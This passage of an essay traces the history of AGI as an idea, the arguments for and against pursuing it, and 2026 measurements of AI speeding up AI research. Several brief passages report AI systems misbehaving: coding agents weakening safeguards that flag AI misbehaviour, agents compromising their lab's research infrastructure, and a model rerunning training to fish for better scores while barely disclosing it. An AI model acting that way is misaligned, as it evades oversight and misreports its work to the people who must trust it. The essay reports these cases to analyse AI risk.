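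Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015, with Thiel among the backers. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which Musk said that many AIs would probably be better than a few, and Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence but to be open source. So they had accepted that such machines were coming and might be dangerous, and concluded that they should build them. Yudkowsky later drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had got "many of us" interested in it. He was probably teasing, since he added that this might one day earn Yudkowsky the Nobel Peace Prize. But his remark about "many of us" is direct testimony, from the man who runs OpenAI, that Yudkowsky's warnings had helped to recruit the people building AGI.

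The communities' vocabulary also spread to the heads of AI companies. In June 2025 Altman described AI's help with research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). A year later Hassabis told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that we would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

### Reddit, X and the jokes

The later forums were open to anyone. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, answered questions on Reddit's r/Futurology in August 2012. Another subreddit, r/singularity, became a place to swap AI news and guess when AGI would arrive, mostly in the hope that it would be soon. On X, formerly Twitter, researchers, executives, investors and anonymous fans argue in front of one another. By contrast, Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called the earlier SL4 a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech"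 one, and said that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

On X, the old disagreement between Goertzel and Yudkowsky became a dispute between two camps. "Doomers" expect a catastrophe, while "effective accelerationists" want AI to advance faster, a position Yudkowsky would have agreed with in 1999. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen posted a stream of messages against the doomers. Lichtenberg (2023) covered the posts for Fortune in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*.

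These communities often spread the idea through memes, which can also signal membership. The phrase "Feel the AGI" means little to an outsider, but someone who uses it shows that they know the community and expect AGI soon, without having to defend a date. If anyone objects, they can say they were joking.

The phrase belongs to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender write in Tech Policy Press that he led chants of it around the office. MIT Technology Review reports only that he "is said to have" led them at team meetings. Neither account is first-hand, so the details are uncertain, but the mood behind the chant is well documented. Sutskever told Heaven that AGI would be "monumental, earth-shattering", with "a before and an after".

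The other well-known joke is that AGI has been "achieved internally", meaning that a laboratory already has it and is keeping it secret. It is funny only to people who half suspect that it might be true. Altman reportedly posted the line on r/singularity in September 2023, then edited the comment to say that it was a joke. If so, he helped to encourage this kind of speculation among fans. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that by January 2025 a serious version of the rumour, about OpenAI, had gone viral on X and Altman was telling fans to calm down.

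### An ideology?

Outsiders have tried to explain belief in AGI as an ideology, a conspiracy theory or a religion. Each comparison can help explain why people came to believe in AGI, but not whether those people are right, and critics often confuse the two questions.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to minds spreading through the universe, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents their thesis that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI go back to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has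 children.

Written records left by the people involved support Gebru and Torres on who knew whom. Yudkowsky recruited his Singularitarians from the Extropians, SL4 ran on a server borrowed from the Extropians, and the institute recruited through a rationalist blog. Goertzel, whom Globaia's guide to the paper places under cosmism, wrote in 2010 of a coming "spacetime engineering".

The TESCREAL bundle is harder to treat as one creed. Ozy Brennan asks in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether the label is informative, and the break between Goertzel and Yudkowsky is a good reason to ask. They shared mailing lists, an employer and a potential donor, yet Goertzel went on trying to build AGI while Yudkowsky came to want it banned, so membership of the bundle can't explain either decision. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that both men think AGI may be the most important thing that ever happens, and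 that this shared premise is what needs explaining. The genealogy does help explain why they share it.

This history gives less support to the claim that the idea of AGI descends from eugenics. The 1999 charter is about finding money, programmers and publicity, and doesn't mention heredity, so the case for that ancestry has to rest on the older history of transhumanism. The argument from ancestry also fits the 2000s better than the 2020s, when people had a simpler reason to take AGI seriously. Goertzel attributes the change of mood around GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to the fact that it "was working better than they had expected it to". Even a real link to eugenics would not make AGI any harder to build.

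### A conspiracy theory?

Heaven argues that AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory", though "not exactly" one, because the idea started on the fringe, reached people in power, and promises a better future to those who see what others miss. Heaven's main reason is that the idea is impossible to debunk, since its definition shifts and believers change their predicted dates. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed its fans in the summer of 2025, they decided that AGI would come a little later. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told Heaven about a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong.

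The comparison to a conspiracy theory is flawed because a conspiracy theory is about a secret plot, and these people published their plans. Heaven acknowledges this and suggests that the plotters may be the technology executives who profit from the idea. But that is a claim about who benefits from AGI talk, and it could be true whether or not AGI is close. The early community did have some secrets. The 1999 charter asked members to treat posts as semi-confidential unless marked public, but its stated reason was to protect business ideas and private details such as income.

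The point about shifting dates is better, but a forecaster should move a date back after a disappointing result. The immortals of Arizona were different because no death could count against their belief. A fair test for believers in AGI is therefore whether they can name a result that would make them much less confident, and some surely can't.

The believers Heaven interviewed rejected the comparison with faith. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI in about five years and fears that it will kill everyone, called it "completely backwards" because he thinks the sceptics are denying the obvious. Goertzel said that pundits had also explained why human flight would never happen. That reply is weak, since pundits have often been right that something would never happen. Krueger's is stronger than it was, after a year in which AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics. Shannon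 Vallor, a philosopher of technology, told Heaven in 2025 that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is coming. One can still doubt that it is, but it is now hard to say that there is no evidence at all.

People who fear AI can also slip into conspiracy thinking, and The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (2026) warns them against it. Conspiracy thinking turns up among both enthusiasts and opponents, so we can't use it to judge which of them is right.

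### A religion?

Talk of AGI is most easily compared to religion, because it has prophets, a day of reckoning and a choice between paradise and destruction. Cohen compares it with the New Age movement, which also expected humanity to enter a better era. Vallor thinks AGI offers hope to people who have stopped believing in other routes to progress, and that the idea of "giving birth to machine gods" flatters the people working on it. Henry Farrell, reviewing a book by Adam Becker in Lawfare, describes Yudkowsky, Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as "gurus" who created a loosely shared vision in which people either use AI to turn the stars into resources or become resources themselves.

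The comparison to religion is a convincing account of the idea's appeal. The Singularity Institute itself used the word "evangelism", and an invitation to work on the world's most important task would attract people who wanted their lives to matter. But the comparison only partly describes how the community behaved. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the central doctrine within a few years of founding a list to promote it, and LessWrong, which he also founded, hosted a detailed case against funding his own institute. Religions have reformers and heretics too, but they don't usually give critics such a prominent platform.

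*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep us safe from it. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who asks for power on the basis of a forecast, but the forecast has to be checked separately.

Ruby Thelot goes further, concluding that because warnings about AI resemble older prophecies of the apocalypse, they are of less concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This doesn't follow. A warning can resemble a myth and still describe a real danger, just as a town beside a river needs to monitor the water level even though many cultures have myths about a great flood.

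Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, describes believers as expecting "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Some enthusiasts do talk like that, but Mark Gubrud's first definition of AGI did not require consciousness, and OpenAI's charter defines it as machines that outperform people at most paid work, which is far short of omnipotence. Maréchal is more persuasive in complaining that politicians and journalists have accepted the movement's conclusions, such as that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, while ignoring the stranger beliefs behind them. Anyone who accepts such a conclusion should be able to defend it without those beliefs.

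Some people now try to do that by pointing to events. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, a left-wing magazine with no roots in the Extropian lists, Futrelle (2026) wrote that a run of recent reports about AI's destructive power was reason enough to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". Such reports are better evidence about the dangers of present systems than about extinction, but anyone can assess them without having read SL4.

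## Why proponents make AGI their focus

Proponents give five main arguments for focusing their work on AGI: it was the original subject of AI research, it would transform the economy, it would help solve other problems, it could speed up its own development, and it is dangerous enough to need early preparation. A reader can accept some of these arguments without accepting the others.

### The original subject of AI research

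Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, another early AGI researcher, made the scientific argument in *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), their introduction to a volume of workshop papers. It runs roughly as follows:

- The founders of AI wanted to understand and build intelligence as a whole.
- A narrow system succeeds because its designers worked out in advance what its task requires. However many such systems we collect, they won't be able to handle a task that nobody anticipated.
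- So anyone who still wants what the founders wanted has to work on generality directly.

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power and must deal with new problems that can arrive at any moment and be about anything. A program that sorts lists doesn't have to adapt in this way, because its programmer has already given it a method that always works. Combining it with a chess engine and a translation program produces a system that can do three things, but someone has to write another program before it can do a fourth.

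Melanie Mitchell's view that people have only specific abilities suited to their surroundings is a problem for this argument. If there is no general intelligence to study, narrow systems might be all that anyone could ever build. Goertzel accepts that every real system will be better at some problems than at others, but replies that systems can still differ in how general they are. At the 2010 AGI conference he proposed a formal definition that separates how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is. His reply seems good enough, since a person who can't do everything is still far more general than Deep Blue.

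Wang and Goertzel also conceded that a program built for one task will nearly always beat a general one at that task. They wanted AGI for situations where no ready-made program exists.

Proponents of AGI were right that combining narrow systems would not produce a general one. But the general-purpose models of the 2020s came from training very large networks to predict text, which looked like a narrow task, and not from the AGI workshops. The proponents' argument is therefore a good reason to want generality, but a weaker reason to think that the people who aim at it directly will be the ones who achieve it.

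### Growth and wages

Sam Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero once powerful AI joined the workforce. The argument behind it, which economists have worked out in more detail, is this:

- Earlier machines took over some tasks, and the people they replaced moved to tasks that machines couldn't do.
- A system that can do most work could also do most of the tasks those people would move to, and its owner could copy it in minutes.
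- So it would raise output more than any single tool has, and could push wages down towards the cost of running it.

The claim about output depends on copying the machines. A company can use its profits to build another factory, but it can't build more workers, so it eventually runs short of people. If a machine can do the workers' jobs, the company can use its profits to buy more machines to do that work, and these earn further profits to buy even more.

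The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why this might not happen. Growth may be limited less by what we do well than by what is essential but hard to improve. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the hours needed to build a house and does that work instantly and for free. People still have to do the other 10%, so the same workforce can build at most ten times as many houses. A more capable AI would raise that limit only if it could take over some of the remaining work.

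A proponent can reply that a tenfold rise would still be extraordinary, since average income in the United States rose by less than that over the whole twentieth century. I think this answers the objection about growth, but the last 10% of the work also matters for wages. As long as people must do it, the rest of the work is held back until they finish, and employers will compete to hire them. If AI can do *all* the work, nobody can charge much more than the machine costs. The choice between "most", the word in OpenAI's charter, and "all" can therefore reverse the prediction about pay.

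Current models are well short of either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology's progress, gave six of them real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its own index of capabilities. But some people already value AI more than many of their colleagues. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what the researchers would actually give up.

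### A tool for solving other problems

Demis Hassabis has long described DeepMind's plan in two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. As an argument:

- Many important problems, such as finding new medicines and materials, are hard because people can't think through enough possibilities.
- A general system could work on any of them.
- So building one is a better use of effort than attacking the problems one at a time.

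Hassabis's best-known scientific success complicates this argument because it came from a narrow system. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, brought him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If narrow systems can do this, we might get the benefits without the risks of AGI.

But AlphaFold had two advantages that most problems don't offer. Biologists had spent about fifty years collecting protein structures that it could learn from, and there was a clear way to score its predictions. General-purpose models have also started to produce original research, especially in mathematics, where they have solved problems that had been open for decades. They produce many results at once, which creates work for whoever has to check them. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised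 fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Proponents have a harder time answering the complaint that many problems persist for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence. We have had a cheap and effective measles vaccine since the 1960s, yet measles still kills around 100,000 people a year. A more intelligent machine might help, for example by designing a vaccine that doesn't need refrigeration, but it can't make a government pay for clinics or make a parent trust a nurse. Hassabis's argument is strong for problems that persist because we lack knowledge, but the claim that intelligence can solve "everything else" is an exaggeration.

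OpenAI applies the same reasoning to the dangers of AI. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. This is a riskier use of the argument, because we would have to trust the system before it had finished the work that was supposed to make it trustworthy. OpenAI admits that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, and that it can't assume safety research will keep up. In October it disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. AI could still do safety research that people can check afterwards, such as finding bugs in a monitoring system, but this is less of an answer the more the research depends on the AI's own judgement.

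### AI that improves AI

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, published the classic version of the feedback argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

- An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- So the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

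In 1965, I. J. Good argued that if a machine far surpassed people at every intellectual task, it could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse updated the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Their version requires AI that can do a researcher's job, but not a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. They argue that once such AI exists, the total amount of research will rise sharply, because the supply of AI labour grows much faster than the supply of human researchers. They think this could fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It would also bring new weapons, new opportunities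 for dictators and other problems faster than institutions usually deal with them.

Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises alone, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI does all the research and takes 12 months to become twice as good at it. It can now do twice as much research per month, but it has already found the easy improvements. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next will take 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the one after that less than 7. In theory, there would be no limit to the number of doublings before the end of the fourth year. But if each doubling takes *three* times as much work as the one before, the next will take 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 18 months, then 27, and progress will slow down even though AI is doing all the research.

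So an explosion requires AI to get better at research faster than research gets harder. Research does get harder. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Nobody has a good estimate of the equivalent figure for AI. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, say that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

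The example also leaves out computing power. An AI researcher with a new idea still has to wait for chips to test it on, and OpenAI expects this to matter more as other obstacles disappear. Hardware would limit the process even if ideas were unlimited. A proponent can accept this and reply that a few doublings before reaching that limit would be enough to change the world.

### Measurements of the feedback

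By late 2026, people could test the argument against some evidence. AI companies were using AI for a large part of their own research, and outsiders had begun to measure the effect.

The amount of work that agents do has risen very quickly. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. This fourfold rise in about two months fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These figures measure effort and expense, so an agent that works all day on a bad idea counts as much as one that fixes an important bug.

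Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement could come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

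None of this directly measures how much faster the research goes. The simplest way to estimate that is Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by how long people would have taken. The Rundown AI notes that people still supervised this work and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if Claude had done the 26% instantly, the research would have gone only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. But AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real figure could be higher.

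METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the result directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

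This is the best evidence so far that the feedback exists, but outsiders can't check much of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, an explanation that is plausible if the research is that valuable but also convenient for Anthropic.

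Human discoveries may explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a method that people developed. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. If a human discovery can speed up progress, another acceleration would not by itself show that a feedback loop had begun.

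Estimates based on the amount of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR's Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. On standard economic assumptions, he still estimates that each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. AI-written code may be less concise, however, and others at METR disagree with him.

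The argument's biggest gap concerns ideas. If AI does everything except think of the important experiments, people's ideas will set the pace, just as the last 10% did for the houses. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of the ability to innovate. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked for a new training method. It used a technique from a recent human paper, which neither model had seen, as the standard of comparison. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

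OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human technique did better but still couldn't match it, which suggests that models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

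This was a single task, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

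The measurements support MacAskill and Moorhouse's premise that AI can speed up AI research. They don't yet show Good's explosion, in which each round of improvement makes the next one faster without much help from people. People still do part of the research, so doubling the AI's ability doesn't double the amount of research done. That could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

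Some proponents make claims that are more modest than Good's and much easier to defend. They think the feedback matters even if it never becomes an explosion. The newsletter Import AI concedes there is little evidence of AI producing paradigm-shifting insights, but predicts that better engineering alone would create much faster and more efficient firms. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* promises an argument that automating AI research justifies some targeted policy whatever the outcome.

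### The size of the stakes

The last argument starts from danger. Its best-known text is a single sentence that many leading AI scientists signed in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ...", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The reasoning behind it is usually something like this:

- AGI might cause human extinction, and the chance is not negligible.
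- Extinction would be so bad that even a small reduction in the chance of it is worth a great deal.
- Preparation takes time, and we may not get much warning.
- So we should start now, even if AGI is uncertain or some way off.

Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a safety programme would cut this to 4.9% (both figures are invented). The programme then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone, and otherwise makes no difference to whether anyone survives. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8 billion × 0.001 = 8 million lives in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes.

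At $10 billion, the programme would cost $1,250 for each life saved, less than the several thousand dollars that the most effective charities need to save one. Longtermists would also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes the total vastly larger, but the argument doesn't depend on including them.

It does depend on the 5%. We can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of AGI to count, so the probability is a considered judgement, and judgements differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The next table keeps the same invented programme, which removes one fiftieth of the risk, and changes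 only the starting probability.

| Chance of extinction without the programme | Reduction in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.98 | 158 million | $63 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 16,000 | $625,000 |
| One in a million | 0.000002 | 160 | $62.5 million |

At a probability of 5%, the programme beats the best charities. At 0.01% it is a poor use of a donor's money, though a government might still pay for it, since American regulators often value a life at more than $10 million. At one in a million it is too expensive even by that standard. The rows differ only in the probability assumed by the person doing the sum. The figure of "eight million lives" is therefore the world's population multiplied by two guesses, the 5% and the programme's effect, although it sounds like a finding.

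The calculation is still useful. It shows how low someone's probability would have to be before they could reasonably ignore the problem, and for precautions that take few resources, that probability is very low. It also shows that sceptics have to make a judgement too, because "effectively zero" is a claim about an unprecedented technology and isn't based on a count of past cases either.

A deeper objection is that the programme might make things worse. Yudkowsky's warnings about AGI helped to recruit some of the people now building it. Suppose the programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction falls to 0.02 points, and the expected number of lives saved falls to 1.6 million. At even odds, both are zero. Huge stakes don't answer this objection, because they multiply the harm as much as the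 benefit.

Proponents can answer that some kinds of preparation are unlikely to backfire. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do. 98% agreed with each of several precautions, including assessing the risks before releasing a model and letting outsiders audit it. Schuett and colleagues had picked people who knew about AGI safety and governance, so their support isn't surprising. But the list is useful because most of these measures would also make sense for a model that posed no threat of extinction.

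Another old objection is that it is too early to prepare, because we can't make a machine safe before we know how it will work. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, although 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. The objection was reasonable in the early 2000s, when Yudkowsky was worrying about machines that nobody knew how to build, but it is much weaker now that there are systems to study. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service used for training. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they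 may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The same premises, different advice

Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of humanity depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He still believed in the intelligence explosion but had lost confidence that people would control it.

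Optimists and pessimists among proponents generally agree that AGI is possible, that it would transform the economy and science, that it could speed up its own development and that it could be catastrophic. OpenAI, for example, calls the potential benefits "enormous" and the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic". Most of their disagreement is about whether safety research can keep up, and whether a country or company that held back would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Goertzel and Yudkowsky parted over much the same questions.

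People who reject the shared premises tend to picture AI differently. Field found two clusters of opinion: one group sees AI as a controllable tool that we can turn off if it misbehaves, and wants AGI sooner, while the other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own and gives more priority to safety. The first group had also heard of fewer ideas from safety research, which Field takes as a reason to explain those ideas better. But it could equally be that people who are already worried read more about safety research.

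The same company can hold both positions at once. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how much AI was accelerating its research. The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about the dangers of that acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Six days later, while METR was still conducting its assessment, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also urged the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports his appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace.

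Critics see commercial motives in this, but a race would also explain it, since each company may want everyone to slow down but not want to be the first. Even a company that wants to slow down may find it difficult. In August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, and the computing power allocated to training and experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

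## The case against AGI as a research goal

The arguments for focusing on AGI all assume that it makes sense as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They use "north-star goal" to mean a single distant aim that a whole field steers by. The sixteen authors, who come from universities, nonprofits and companies including Google, presented the paper at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. It is a position paper and doesn't report an experiment. They don't claim that AGI is impossible, and they decline to define it because the lack of an agreed definition is one of their objections.

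They argue that AI research already suffers from six problems, which they call traps, and that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

### The six traps

People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they share a word and assume that they also share a goal. "AGI" is now so familiar that listeners rarely ask what a speaker means by it, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain of news stories and marketing that repeat claims about AGI uncritically. Salvaggio (2025), one of those colleagues, gives a clearer example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. In an interview, the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's former adviser on AI, started with a machine that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer". They considered several stronger and weaker versions before settling on systems that can replace people in "cognitively demanding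 jobs", a description that Salvaggio notes could also fit a calculator.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see hiding disagreement about what AGI means as a trap, but they don't object to the disagreement itself. Some scholars, for example, think disagreement about what "privacy" means is healthy because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues, who devised the levels of AGI, with avoiding the trap.

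*Supercharging bad science* means that a vague goal makes weak research easier to get away with. In the paper's example, researchers built a model that could link particular objects with their wider visual context, and called this evidence of "imagination" without showing that it was anything like the human ability. A scientist testing a claim should also be able to say which result would count against it, but hardly any result would count against the claim that a model is a step towards AGI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has likewise called the concept too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically".

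The paper adds that AI researchers often confuse engineering with science. Engineers succeed if what they build works, while scientists also want to know whether it works for the reason they proposed. Salvaggio compares this to building a bridge. If the bridge bears the weight, the engineers have done their job, but they haven't confirmed that bridges understand gravity.

*Presuming value-neutrality* is treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices. Defining "intelligence" involves such choices, as defining "health" does, because it requires deciding which abilities are desirable. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments. Their formula gives simpler environments more weight, which is a choice but hardly a political one. OpenAI's definition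 of AGI, which counts only economically valuable work, would have been a better example.

The paper uses OpenAI's definition to illustrate the *goal lottery*, which researchers lose when they adopt a goal because of luck, money or circumstances rather than its merit. A system that helped people care for sick relatives at home would barely count towards OpenAI's AGI, because nobody pays for most of that work. The paper's other examples are the decades in which the field neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems, and the habit of chasing top scores on benchmarks. AGI is an odd example of the goal lottery, though, because for years the incentives discouraged researchers from pursuing it. In 2010, Legg was still getting eye-rolls for mentioning it at conferences.

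Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that even the ARC tests, which François Chollet designed to reward learning over memorised skill, would escape score-chasing. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. These results partly support the doubt, because someone who quotes only one of them can make the same model look mediocre or nearly perfect. But the test also produced good evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games efficiently, which is the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

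Developers incur *generality debt* when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The term is modeled on technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. The paper lists eight things that "generality" can mean in machine learning, including the variety of a model's tasks, the variety of its data, and whether its performance surprises people. A developer who doesn't choose among them can't test for any of them. An engineer also can't check a product under normal operating conditions if its maker advertises it for every condition. Salvaggio gives the example of some experts who accept AI's growing use of electricity in the hope that AGI will provide a solution to the climate crisis.

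The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is leaving out people who ought to have a say in the goals. Salvaggio observes that labour unions have contributed little to the discussion, even though AGI is supposed to affect everyone's work. The paper cites a reported agreement under which OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, and questions whether that target would lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities. It also criticizes journalists for repeating claims that AI can replace experts without asking those experts. Universities are at a disadvantage too, because pursuing AGI requires enormous computing power and even the best of them have only a fraction of what the companies have.

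### What the critics want instead

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers be specific about what they are trying to achieve, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more communities and disciplines help to choose those goals. Pursuing many goals and routes would mean spreading computing power more evenly, because most of it now goes towards AGI.

The history of neural networks partly supports the argument for pursuing a wider range of approaches to AI. A field that had pursued more approaches might not have neglected neural networks, which proved so productive, for so long. But neural networks did best once companies concentrated huge resources on a few very large models. Spreading the same computing power across a hundred projects might have left each too small to show what large models could do.

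The paper also considers whether a better definition of AGI would be enough. It doesn't rule this out, but gives two main reasons for doubt. First, people usually want AGI as a single vision to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. Second, the words "intelligence" and "general" suggest so much that a careful definition won't stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto them. The second reason is stronger, because OpenAI has had a published definition since 2018 and its president still announced AGI in 2026 without referring to any definition.

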